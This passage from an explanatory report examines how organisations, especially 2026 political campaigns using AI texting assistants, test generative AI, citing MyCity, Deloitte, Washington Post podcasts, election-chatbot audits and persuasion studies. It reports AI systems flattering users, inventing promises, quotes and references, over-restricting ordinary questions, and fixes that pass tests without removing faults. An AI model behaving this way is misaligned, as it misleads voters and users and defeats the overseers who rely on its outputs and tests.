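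Other errors were harder to see. In an email to Deloitte, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations noted that three references to a court case carried the number of an unrelated migration case. The report also cited paragraph 30 of a source for a quotation that came from paragraph 9. The department asked for a full check of every reference. Deloitte disclosed in its revised report that it had used GPT-4o, and it agreed to a partial refund. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that even the revised version needed more work and that the department replaced it in February 2026.

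Deloitte was an experienced user of AI. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) notes that the firm promotes its own wide use of AI and stresses that people must always review the output. Deloitte's report may have been reviewed, but nobody can have checked every reference against its source, because anyone who did would have found that some of the cited works were missing.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

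The Washington Post tested "Your Personal Podcast" before releasing it in December 2025. The product gives each user of the newspaper's app an audio briefing based on their reading history. One language model turns a Post article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the result, as the newspaper's head of product explained in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025). *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours of the release, staff had found invented quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong person, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

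A few days later, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reported results from the company's internal review. Over three rounds, testers had marked each script as publishable or not, and between 68 and 84 per cent of the scripts failed. The review also concluded that more small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much and might add risk. The product review team still recommended release, with a label saying the tool was unfinished and could make errors.

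The failure rates probably overstate how many scripts contained serious errors. The company had told testers to fail a script when in doubt, because it wanted to find as many problems as possible. Tani does not report how many failed scripts contained an invented quote and how many had lesser faults. The Post also defended the release as normal product development, in which a beta comes before the real launch. But its subscribers could already hear the errors, and the newspaper's union asked why it should support technology held to a lower standard than its journalists. The Post kept the podcasts running, and in May 2026 Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) still described the newspaper as experimenting with them.

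The Deloitte and Post cases need different remedies. Somebody at Deloitte needed to open the cited sources. The Post's testers had already delivered a clear result, so more testing would have helped little. The Post needed a rule, agreed before the test, on what result would stop the launch. Such a rule matters most when a deadline is close, as it always is in a campaign. A manager who has already announced a product, or paid for it, can nearly always find a reason to accept a bad score.

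MyCity's developers may have felt similar pressure. At a panel in March 2024, shortly before the bot's errors became public, a co-founder of Nuvalence praised city officials for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and for not using concerns to slow things down. The remark gives some sense of the mood of the project, but it isn't evidence that the city ignored a bad test result.

### Why a few good answers mislead

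People constantly judge ability from small samples, which works fairly well with other people. A city employee who can list the permits a new restaurant needs will almost certainly know whether it has to accept cash. MyCity could list the permits but got the question about cash wrong.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for how people infer where else a system will succeed from what they have seen it get right or wrong. The researchers collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. Participants learned whether one question had been answered correctly and then judged whether a related question would be. Their judgements were regular enough for software to predict, but the models' successes did not follow the same pattern.

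The researchers then compared models on the questions people would choose to ask them. When mistakes have serious consequences, people use a model only for questions they feel sure it can answer. In those cases, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones. Their good answers made people confident about related questions, including some that the models got wrong. Weaker models make enough visible mistakes that their users stay careful.

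Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a related error. People expected an AI system to struggle with the maths problems that humans find hard and manage the easy ones, but its success had no relation to how difficult the problems were for humans. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to foresee.

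The wording of the answers adds to the problem. People who write in precise, confident sentences usually know the subject, but a model writes that way whether or not the content is right. MyCity stated without qualification that no regulation in the city required businesses to accept cash. Deloitte's wrong references had case numbers and paragraph numbers, as correct ones do. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

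Experience protects users less than one might expect, because they learn only from the mistakes they notice. Someone who has accepted a hundred answers without checking them will remember them all as successes. A campaign worker who has drafted speeches with a chatbot for a year has learned a good deal about its style, which is visible on the page, but perhaps very little about its errors on voting rules.

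### Why demonstrations go well

At the MyCity launch, the commissioner for small businesses asked the bot how to start a restaurant, and it listed the steps and permits. This was close to the easiest question he could have chosen, because the city's web pages cover it directly and an audience is unlikely to notice an item missing from a list. "Can I make my restaurant cash-free?" is harder because it has one right answer, and the bot needs information about a particular law to give it.

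A restaurant owner who also spoke at the event said she used the site every day and it answered her questions. Her praise was good evidence that the bot was convenient but weaker evidence that it was accurate, since people mostly ask such a bot about things they do not know.

Real users also write less carefully than presenters. The New York City Comptroller's auditors got no useful answer when they asked for a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one when they wrote "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" changed the response. The auditors said such differences may most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

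Building something that performs well in a demonstration takes little effort. The Post's head of product told Digiday that reaching the demo stage had not been difficult and that refining the podcast was trickier (*The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*). For the campaign in the example, the vendor's demonstration will probably include a question that a position paper answers, such as "What is her plan for housing?", but probably not a hurried message from a voter who moved last month and wants to know which polling place to use.

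### Why approved documents do not guarantee correct answers

At the launch, Adams said the bot would give only accurate information because it could not search the whole internet. Many vendors make a similar promise. Retrieval does generally reduce fabrication, but the model can still draw wrong conclusions from the documents it is given.

An answer can be wrong even if every document is correct. If the documents do not cover the question, the model may answer that no rule exists. The search may retrieve a passage on a similar subject instead of the relevant one. The model may also omit an exception, merge two rules, or fill a gap with something it learned in training. The city never published an analysis of which of these caused the answer about cash.

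The Post's podcasts are a clearer case. The software started from the newspaper's own articles, so it did not have to search 2,000 pages for a fact. A second language model, which could also make mistakes, checked each script, but invented quotes still got through.

Tighter restrictions can also replace wrong answers with missing ones. After the first reports, New York appeared to limit the questions that the bot would answer. By the summer of 2025, it was responding to questions about rubbish collection and business licences by saying that it knew only about New York City government topics, even though both are city government topics. OTI itself reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. A missing answer is usually less harmful than illegal advice, but an assistant that never answers would get a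 perfect score in a campaign that tests only for false statements.

### How typical are these failures?

OTI complained that the auditors relied on "isolated examples" and ignored the bot's overall performance. The objection has some force, because reporters look for failures and The Markup asked about subjects on which a wrong answer would matter. Such questions can show that a fault exists but not how often users meet it. By either side's figures, most of MyCity's answers were acceptable. But if the Comptroller's range for August held for all 2,200 questions that people asked that summer, between 160 and 330 did not get an accurate answer.

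The same problem affects any attempt to judge deployments in general from the news. Suppose 1,000 organisations deploy a system and 20 of them have a serious failure that becomes public. The failure rate is 2 per cent if every serious failure becomes public, but 20 per cent if only one in ten does. Nobody knows what share becomes public, and for generative AI even the number of organisations deploying it is hard to establish, so a collection of scandals is compatible with almost any failure rate.

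Relying on cases that made the news also distorts the picture of testing. Newspapers wrote about MyCity, Deloitte and the Post because the names are prominent and the errors were embarrassing. The Post's test results became public only because someone shared them with a reporter. An organisation that tested a chatbot, disliked the results and dropped the project would rarely make the news, and neither would one that launched without testing and was lucky.

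## What can go wrong when a political campaign uses generative AI?

A campaign that lets an AI system speak for its candidate runs the same risks as New York City and the Washington Post, and some others. The system can make a promise the candidate never made, or give two voters opposite answers. It can give a wrong election date too late for anyone to correct it. The evidence for these failures ranges from experiments with tens of thousands of people to a reporter's chat about snacks. Little of it comes from the products that campaigns used in the 2026 US midterm elections.

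Testing helps prevent accidents but not deliberate fakes, which get more press. Deseret News (2026) describes an AI-generated video, paid for by the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton, in which his Republican rival John Cornyn dances with a Democrat. The makers of such a video know that it is false, so they would learn nothing new from a test.

### How campaigns texted voters in 2026

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI". His campaign still used chatbots to text voters, a decision he called probably its most complicated. He wanted people to feel that someone was listening, and the chatbots could talk with far more people than his staff and volunteers.

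The products work in similar ways. In Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a co-founder of the vendor Convos explains that a campaign provides the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events. A Republican strategist told KERA News that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos advises campaigns to keep the first text short, with an introduction and a question.

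A candidate may have an AI system talking to voters about her record that her staff never had a chance to test. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Convos prepared an AI assistant with Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and details of the election. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received a message and over 10,000 answered. Taylor's own campaign did not run the assistant, and its spokesperson said that it could not control what outside groups did.

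CBS News reported that Vector Political, another vendor, had sent over 3 million texts and held 35,000 conversations by late October. That is a little more than one conversation per hundred texts, and the Wisconsin figures give a similar rate. But a partner at Vector told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. Perhaps many of the replies are requests to stop, which don't become conversations. This report's invented campaign also has 35,000 conversations, as many as Vector held for all its clients, so most small campaigns should expect fewer.

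Even a low reply rate to campaign texts can produce thousands of messages in a short time, as Convos's chief executive points out in *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies* (Carroll). This makes the usual safeguard, human approval, hard to apply. Defending Digital Campaigns' *Sample AI Use Policy* allows only the campaign manager or a designated AI lead to approve AI content for external use, and neither can approve thousands of replies when voters expect them within seconds.

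### What vendors say about limits and testing

Carroll told Urban Milwaukee that Convos relies only on data from its client, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, which use large language models to create new content. CBS News, however, says these texting agents run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. Both descriptions can be partly right. MyCity also drew on approved pages, but a general model wrote its answers. A campaign should ask its vendor what the assistant does when the documents don't contain the answer, and then test it with such a question.

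Vendors have published little about their tests. Civox, which sold AI phone calls in the 2024 elections, said it had tested its product rigorously, but some of its testing was on voters. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* reports that Civox worked with about a dozen campaigns over four months and made hundreds of thousands of calls to test its technology. A vendor learns a lot that way, but the voters its customers want to win over hear the mistakes.

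Nathan Rifkin, who co-runs a texting company that serves progressive campaigns and competes with AI texting vendors, told KERA News that AI chatbots can give false information and that people can lead them to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. He has a commercial interest in saying so. But the AI texting vendors admit that their clients dislike publicity, so a campaign whose assistant made serious mistakes would have little reason to disclose them.

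### The failures to look for

For the campaign in the example, the table lists the main failures, each with a message from a voter that might bring it out.

| Failure | A message that might reveal it |
|---|---|
| A promise that the candidate has not made | "What will she do about my rent?", if no position paper covers rent |
| Different commitments to different voters | The same question about bus fares from a daily passenger and from someone who opposes subsidies |
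| An invented web address or phone number | "where do i sign up to help" |
| A political slant that is not the candidate's | "Why should I vote for her?" |
| Wrong voting information | "is it too late to register" |
| A false statement on a subject nobody prepared | "I heard she wants to ban gas cars" |
| False facts used as arguments | "Convince me" |
| A missed request to stop | "lose my number" |

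Testers can easily forget to check whether an AI texting system recognises requests to opt out. Convos told Campaigns and Elections that its system can recognise from context when somebody wants no more texts. A tester can check this in a few minutes by asking to be left alone in ten different ways without using the word "stop".

### Invented promises and web addresses

Generative AI can invent campaign promises. In *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, a Brennan Center for Justice essay, LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) describe asking ChatGPT, in its first year, for a social media advertisement for a fictional candidate. The advertisement promised that the candidate would create local jobs and lower the cost of prescription drugs, although the request had mentioned neither. Other requests produced web addresses and social media accounts that did not exist. The request was politically neutral,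 but the result leaned liberal, calling a vote for the candidate a "Vote for Progress" and supporting a pathway to citizenship for immigrants. Other AI tools wrote very similar advertisements with the same kinds of fault.

The trial is weak evidence about current products because it used 2023 tools and a handful of requests, and LaChapelle and Tucker did not count how often each fault occurred. They also seem to have given ChatGPT very little information about the candidate. Political advertisements nearly always contain promises, so the model supplied the usual ones. An assistant in 2026 has position papers to work from, which should help a good deal, but it will also lack information whenever a voter asks about something the papers leave out.

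A promise invented by AI can embarrass the candidate, and LaChapelle and Tucker warn that if it appears in a request for money, the campaign may also face questions about fraud. They add that false content can easily slip through when a campaign lacks the staff to read everything the software writes. AI now produces much more for staff to read. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* reports that the Republican firm Push Digital Group uses AI to create hundreds of variants of an advertisement automatically.

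### Different commitments to different voters

LaChapelle and Tucker also expected AI tools to contradict themselves when adapting a message to different groups. A tool may emphasise different issues to suit each audience, and may even take different positions on the same issue. They argue that a human team is more consistent. They did not measure the effect, but the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 showed that a model can drift towards agreeing with whoever is using it.

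This fault is hard to notice because a reviewer who saw only one answer would probably approve it. A passenger reads that the candidate wants to keep fares low, while a taxpayer reads that she wants the bus service to pay for itself. To find the contradiction, somebody has to send the same question as several invented voters with different opinions and compare the answers.

### Wrong voting information

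Most of the evidence that generative AI gets voting dates and rules wrong comes from public chatbots. PBS reported that in early 2024 Meta's Llama 2 gave testers the false answer that Californians could vote by text message. Chatbots can also get endorsements wrong. The Utah consultant Matt Lusty told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and that it recommended a candidate because of a Donald Trump endorsement the candidate did not have.

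A campaign's assistant should do better, since the campaign can supply the correct dates. Questions about whether somebody can still register, or where they vote, are harder because the answers may depend on the person's address and on what they have already done, and the assistant may not know either. Old documents are another likely source of error. If a leaflet from the primary hasn't been removed, the assistant may retrieve its date and give a wrong answer, even though the answer matches an approved document.

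### When the conversation leaves the script

In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, announced that she was using an AI caller named Ashley, made by Civox and a partner company, which had already completed more than 1,000 calls. The Associated Press tried Ashley in a demonstration and described the results in a report carried by iNFOnews. Ashley said it was an AI, described the candidate's positions on health care and education accurately, and tactfully handled pointed questions about election integrity and her opponent. But when the conversation turned to snacks, it said that Cheetos were known for being "both delicious and health-conscious".

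Civox's founders said they had tested whether Ashley could answer questions about Daniels's policies and how she differed from her rivals. The company's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, called the mistake unrepresentative and said they had tested politics much more than food. That was a reasonable use of limited time, and a wrong answer about Cheetos will change hardly any votes. But voters choose the subject, and one may ask about a vaccine or an immigration application, where a confidently invented answer could do real harm. A campaign that can't test such subjects thoroughly can at least check that the assistant declines to discuss them.

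Two months later, a reporter tested Civox's caller for another candidate, Peter Dixon of California. The San Francisco Standard's *This Silicon Valley candidate is using freakishly smart AI bots* describes how he tried to confuse it with false claims. He said he had heard that Dixon would take away his coffee. The caller replied that Dixon had no such plans, and that understanding the importance of small pleasures like morning coffee was part of his approach to policy. The reporter then made up a story about Dixon spending long nights playing soccer. The caller answered that there was no record of soccer affecting Dixon's responsibilities.

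The reporter was impressed, and the conversation was fluent, but a stricter tester might have failed both answers. Civox worked from a long questionnaire that each campaign filled in, and Dixon's is unlikely to have included a position on coffee. The reply about soccer was reassuring but did not correct the false claim, so a real voter could have hung up believing that Dixon spent his nights playing soccer. Whether these answers count as failures depends on rules that the campaign has to write before the test.

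A customer may know little about the system it is testing. Ashley, for example, combined more than 20 AI models, and Civox would not say whether any came from companies that restrict political campaigning.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Campaigns want a chatbot to win votes and give correct answers, but some settings that make it more persuasive also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then rated the accuracy of 466,769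 claims the models made, mostly by using a model with web search. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction raised the number of checkable claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, but the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A campaign manager might easily write such an instruction as a safety measure, because it sounds like a way to prevent false statements.

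Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. About 29.7 per cent of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average, and the number of claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.1. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, so a voter would see about seven times as many.

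The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore restrict its assistant to a short list of checked facts. It would probably lose some persuasive force, because the number of claims does seem to matter, but it would lose none by removing the false ones.

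Personalisation is easier to give up, so a campaign worried about contradictory commitments can switch off most of it without losing much persuasive effect. Giving the model information about the participant's attitudes or background added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point. The researchers varied only how the model argued for a fixed position, so the result does not cover a chatbot that changes its position to please the voter.

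Changing the model can have a large effect even when the instructions stay the same. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. A vendor that judged the newer version only by its effect on voters would have missed the drop in accuracy.

These experiments differ from campaign texting in that the participants were paid, the models had no campaign documents to draw on, and newer models have since replaced them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), more recent models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, writing an average of 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A texting assistant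 that sends two sentences at a time will probably persuade less than the chatbots in these experiments. It also has room for fewer false claims in each reply, but that doesn't show that any given claim is more likely to be true. However, Vector told KERA News that some people talk to its agent for hours.

### Why a campaign is a hard place to test

Jackson and Harper (2025) found that campaigns had very little time to learn to use generative AI tools or to identify their risks. Their study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, is called *Promise and Peril* and drew on 20 interviews about how campaigns had used generative AI. They spoke to consultants and vendors from both parties, technology professionals and others between October and December 2024, half before the election and half after.

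Campaigns still have little time to prepare before a vote, even though the tools are more familiar now. In Wisconsin, Defend Our Courts had the idea of using an assistant less than two months before the vote, and the conversations took place over almost three weeks. That left about five weeks for the contract, the documents and any testing. A campaign that finds a serious fault in the fifth week has to choose between launching with it, removing the affected subject, and giving up the project.

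Most campaign staff leave after a single election. A staff member who discovers in October that the assistant confuses early voting with postal voting will probably work somewhere else by January, and the campaign itself may no longer exist. The vendor is still there at the next election and keeps records of past conversations, so it may know far more about the assistant's typical mistakes than any of its customers. Campaigns should ask the vendor about these mistakes before they write their own test questions.

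The system being tested can also change during the campaign. In the 2024 presidential race, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. each had a chatbot that imitated them, and OpenAI suspended both. Jackson and Harper report that Kennedy's chatbot returned after switching to another model provider. Test results from the first version would have been a poor guide to the second.

More often, the campaign's message changes. In one week, a candidate might respond to a factory closure, drop a tax proposal and add a new line of attack. Each change requires new documents, and outdated ones may remain among them. If the tax proposal is still there, the assistant can go on defending it, and last week's test will have marked that answer as correct. The campaign has to update the test's expected answers along with the documents, while its staff are busy responding to the news.

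Political campaigns, unlike most organisations, have opponents who look for their mistakes full-time. An opponent's staff can text the assistant as easily as any voter, and they can repeat a question until they get a bad answer. If a question produces an embarrassing reply once in 200 attempts on average, somebody who asks it 200 times has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one. They can then publish a screenshot of that reply and leave out the rest. Campaigns already use rivals' own words against them. In March 2026, according to Deseret News, the Republicans' national Senate committee released an AI-generated video of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading out his old social media posts. A campaign should therefore give the most damaging questions a far larger share of its tests than they have of voters' messages.

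### Who held back, and who gains most

In 2024, many campaigns considered generative AI and decided against it. More than 30 companies had offered them AI products, but DT Next found from interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns that only a handful of candidates were using any. Officials from both parties said that voters in internal polls were nervous about the technology. The true number of users may have been somewhat higher, because some customers agreed to buy only if the public never found out.

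Campaigns that used generative AI did not always benefit. Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, used the AI software Civox to call almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. Nearly all of them hung up within seconds, so the software had little opportunity to say anything false.

Campaigns held back more because they feared a bad reaction than because they had measured the systems' errors. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Route Fifty (*AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025) that campaign staff had avoided harmful uses in 2024 mainly because they believed voters would punish candidates who made deepfakes. He added that this belief was crumbling in both parties. If caution depends on what voters will tolerate, it will fade as they get used to AI, even if the systems are still not accurate enough.

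The case for using these tools is strongest for small campaigns. LaChapelle and Tucker note that well-funded campaigns can already afford large digital teams, while cheap software gives other campaigns capabilities they never had. Mouzykantskii told The San Francisco Standard that an automated AI call costs between 5 and 15 cents, compared with $1.25 to $1.50 for each number a human caller dials, and a political consultant confirmed the figures. At those rates, 10,000 calls would cost at most $1,500 with AI and at least $12,500 with human callers. Daniels valued Ashley for what her campaign could learn from voters through it. She told Jackson and Martin (2024), in *Forget Deepfakes*, that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023, while Ashley cost her campaign much less and could ask open-ended questions.

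Human volunteers also misstate policies and mix up dates, and a campaign with too few of them may leave most voters' questions unanswered. An AI assistant that is right nearly all the time could well do better. But the campaigns that save the most by using one also have the fewest people to test it, and the price per call does not include the time those people spend testing.

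## What can an outsider see, and does it stay the same after the test?

Anyone who can text the campaign's assistant can test it. The tester sends a question, reads the reply and compares it with what the candidate would be willing to say. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Black-box tests can find many of the faults that would embarrass a candidate, but they reveal much less about the causes. A result also describes the system only as it was on the day of the test.

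### What questions and answers leave hidden

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access, in which an auditor can only put questions to a model and read its answers, with two other kinds. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about the system, such as its training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper concludes that both allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

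They argue in part that, without further assumptions, no finite number of test questions can guarantee how a system will answer others. A black-box test can therefore reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Their example is a model that panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare sample conversations with conservative and liberal users. A white-box auditor could check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between the two groups. Finding no difference would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of sample conversations.

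Causes are also hard to see from outside. If the assistant wrongly gives a voter the date of the primary, the software may have retrieved an old leaflet or the model may have ignored the right document, but the voter sees the same date either way. Asking the assistant to explain its answer won't settle which happened because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached them.

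They also warn that a developer who knows the test can, even without bad intent, correct the answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. For example, if a campaign reports a wrong date and the vendor corrects it by adding a line to the system's instructions, the system may pass that question next time but still give the wrong date to a voter who words it differently. The campaign should withhold some of its questions from the vendor and reword the ones it has reported before testing again.

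Much of the paper matters less for a narrow use because it is about audits of powerful general models, where further training might bring out dangerous abilities. A campaign with a few staff could do nothing with a model's parameters anyway. Outside-the-box information is much more useful to a campaign, and easier to get. A vendor can hand over the system prompt, the list of documents, the faults that earlier customers found, and a log of the passages retrieved for each answer. Somebody could use that log to settle the question of the old leaflet in a minute.

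*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also makes a good argument for black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for any informative audit, and argues that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. An expert who studied only the model would never find the leaflet. But the guarantee holds only if testers question the same system that the public uses, and many question a different one.

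### The 2024 test by election officials

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news organisation Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They used software to send 26 questions that a voter might ask to five models through their APIs: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Teams of testers then voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, biased or harmful. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that a majority of the testers judged 51 per cent of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40 per cent harmful.

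GPT-4 was wrong about one time in five, and Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time. All five models gave wrong instructions for registering to vote in Nevada. Four left out same-day registration and gave a deadline weeks before the election. Llama 2's false answer about voting by text message also came from this test. When testers asked where to vote in various postcodes, GPT-4 did best because it linked to official websites instead of listing polling places. A campaign could instruct its own assistant to do the same.

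The companies objected to the use of APIs. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use a different product, Meta AI. He said that Meta AI had answered most of the same questions by directing users to official sources. Google said that its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic said that its newly announced pop-up, which would send Claude's users to a voting website, would not appear through the API. Angwin and colleagues had listed the API as a limitation, along with the small and unrepresentative sample. They replied that many apps run on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it.

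Meta's objection was reasonable as a defence of Meta AI, but it implies that an organisation building on a developer's model does not get the safeguards in the developer's own chatbot. Newer models have replaced all five, but this part of the dispute is still current. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now includes voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. A campaign can't assume that its assistant has the same information because it runs on an OpenAI model.

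### The same dispute in October 2026

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned a larger test before the 2026 midterms. It covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9 per cent of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or make a similar mistake. Across all subjects, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error.

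The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. That is worse than giving dates that are too early, because a voter who trusts the answer will register too late.

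An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that the researchers had run part of the study through an API, so some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. The group answered that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those from the website and found them comparable. That was the right check to make, but it was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge how many questions it covered or how closely the answers matched.

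Other research shows that results can differ a good deal between the API and the chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through each route, within seconds of each other. The API answers were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and slightly more consistent. Some differences were much larger. One test described a personal conflict in two versions with the moral roles reversed, and checked whether the model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the chatbot. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 beat GPT 5.3 through the API but lost to it in ChatGPT, so a buyer who relied on the API scores would have picked the model that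 did worse in ChatGPT.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chatbot. They added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts, but the average gap, ignoring direction, shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and similar settings didn't reliably help either. Developers don't reveal exactly which version runs behind a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from different models. The researchers also switched off web search where they could and asked no voting questions, so the study can't show whether Anthropic's election safeguards would have helped.

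Testing through the API can also make a model look worse than it does in the chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT, but the difference was smaller. So Anthropic may be right that safeguards were missing, and the nonprofit may be right that this hardly changed the answers to its questions, but nobody can tell without asking those questions through both the API and the chat product.

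### Test what voters will meet

The safest rule is to test the exact application voters will use, and to reach it the way they will. For the invented campaign, this means texting the real number from an ordinary phone, with the final instructions and documents in place. A preview screen on the vendor's website may leave out a guardrail, or show the whole of a reply that the texting service cuts short.

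Testing by phone is slow. If the vendor offers a faster way to submit questions, the campaign can use it for most of them, repeat a few dozen by phone, and compare the answers. If the answers differ in substance, only the phone results count.

The campaign should also get written permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026, *Silent Updates*) examined the terms of nine model developers and found that six restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses about competing products that could be read that way. A developer is unlikely to act against a campaign for testing the assistant it uses, but a sentence in the contract permitting the tests removes the doubt.

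### Why a passed test expires

Even a perfect test of the right application may soon be out of date, because the system can change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early and well-known demonstration. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

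The researchers had told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so, with answers averaging 638 characters. The June version did not. It answered in about four characters and called nearly every number composite, and because half the numbers were prime, it was right about half the time. Without the instruction, the March version was right only 59.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the drop came more from the instruction no longer working than from GPT-4 getting worse at arithmetic. Both models are long obsolete, but a campaign relies on instructions too, and a line such as "never give a polling place address" may stop working when the model is updated.

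A customer may not notice that a model's version has changed, because the name often stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall describe how DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic and Google also offer names that move to newer versions automatically. Kirgis and colleagues tested one such API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. OpenAI gave no advance notice of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

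How often this happens is harder to establish. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first fragment of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, most of which ran models whose parameters anyone can download. So most services appeared stable over a period about as long as a campaign. However, the method is extremely sensitive, and many of the changes it detects may be too small for a voter to notice. It also needs probabilities that only some APIs provide, so a vendor might be able to use it, but a campaign with only a phone can't.

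Changes to the product around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. For its report *AI and Elections* (2026), the nonprofit States United put voting questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. During the study, around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6 per cent of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website. None of the links-only answers did, because they contained no text in which to recommend it. The summaries returned on some later dates and then disappeared again. A test that ended in January would therefore have missed the links-only answers that many users saw after the change.

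A campaign's own edits to its instructions and position papers likewise mean that voters no longer meet quite the assistant that passed.

### A false story about a Senate candidate

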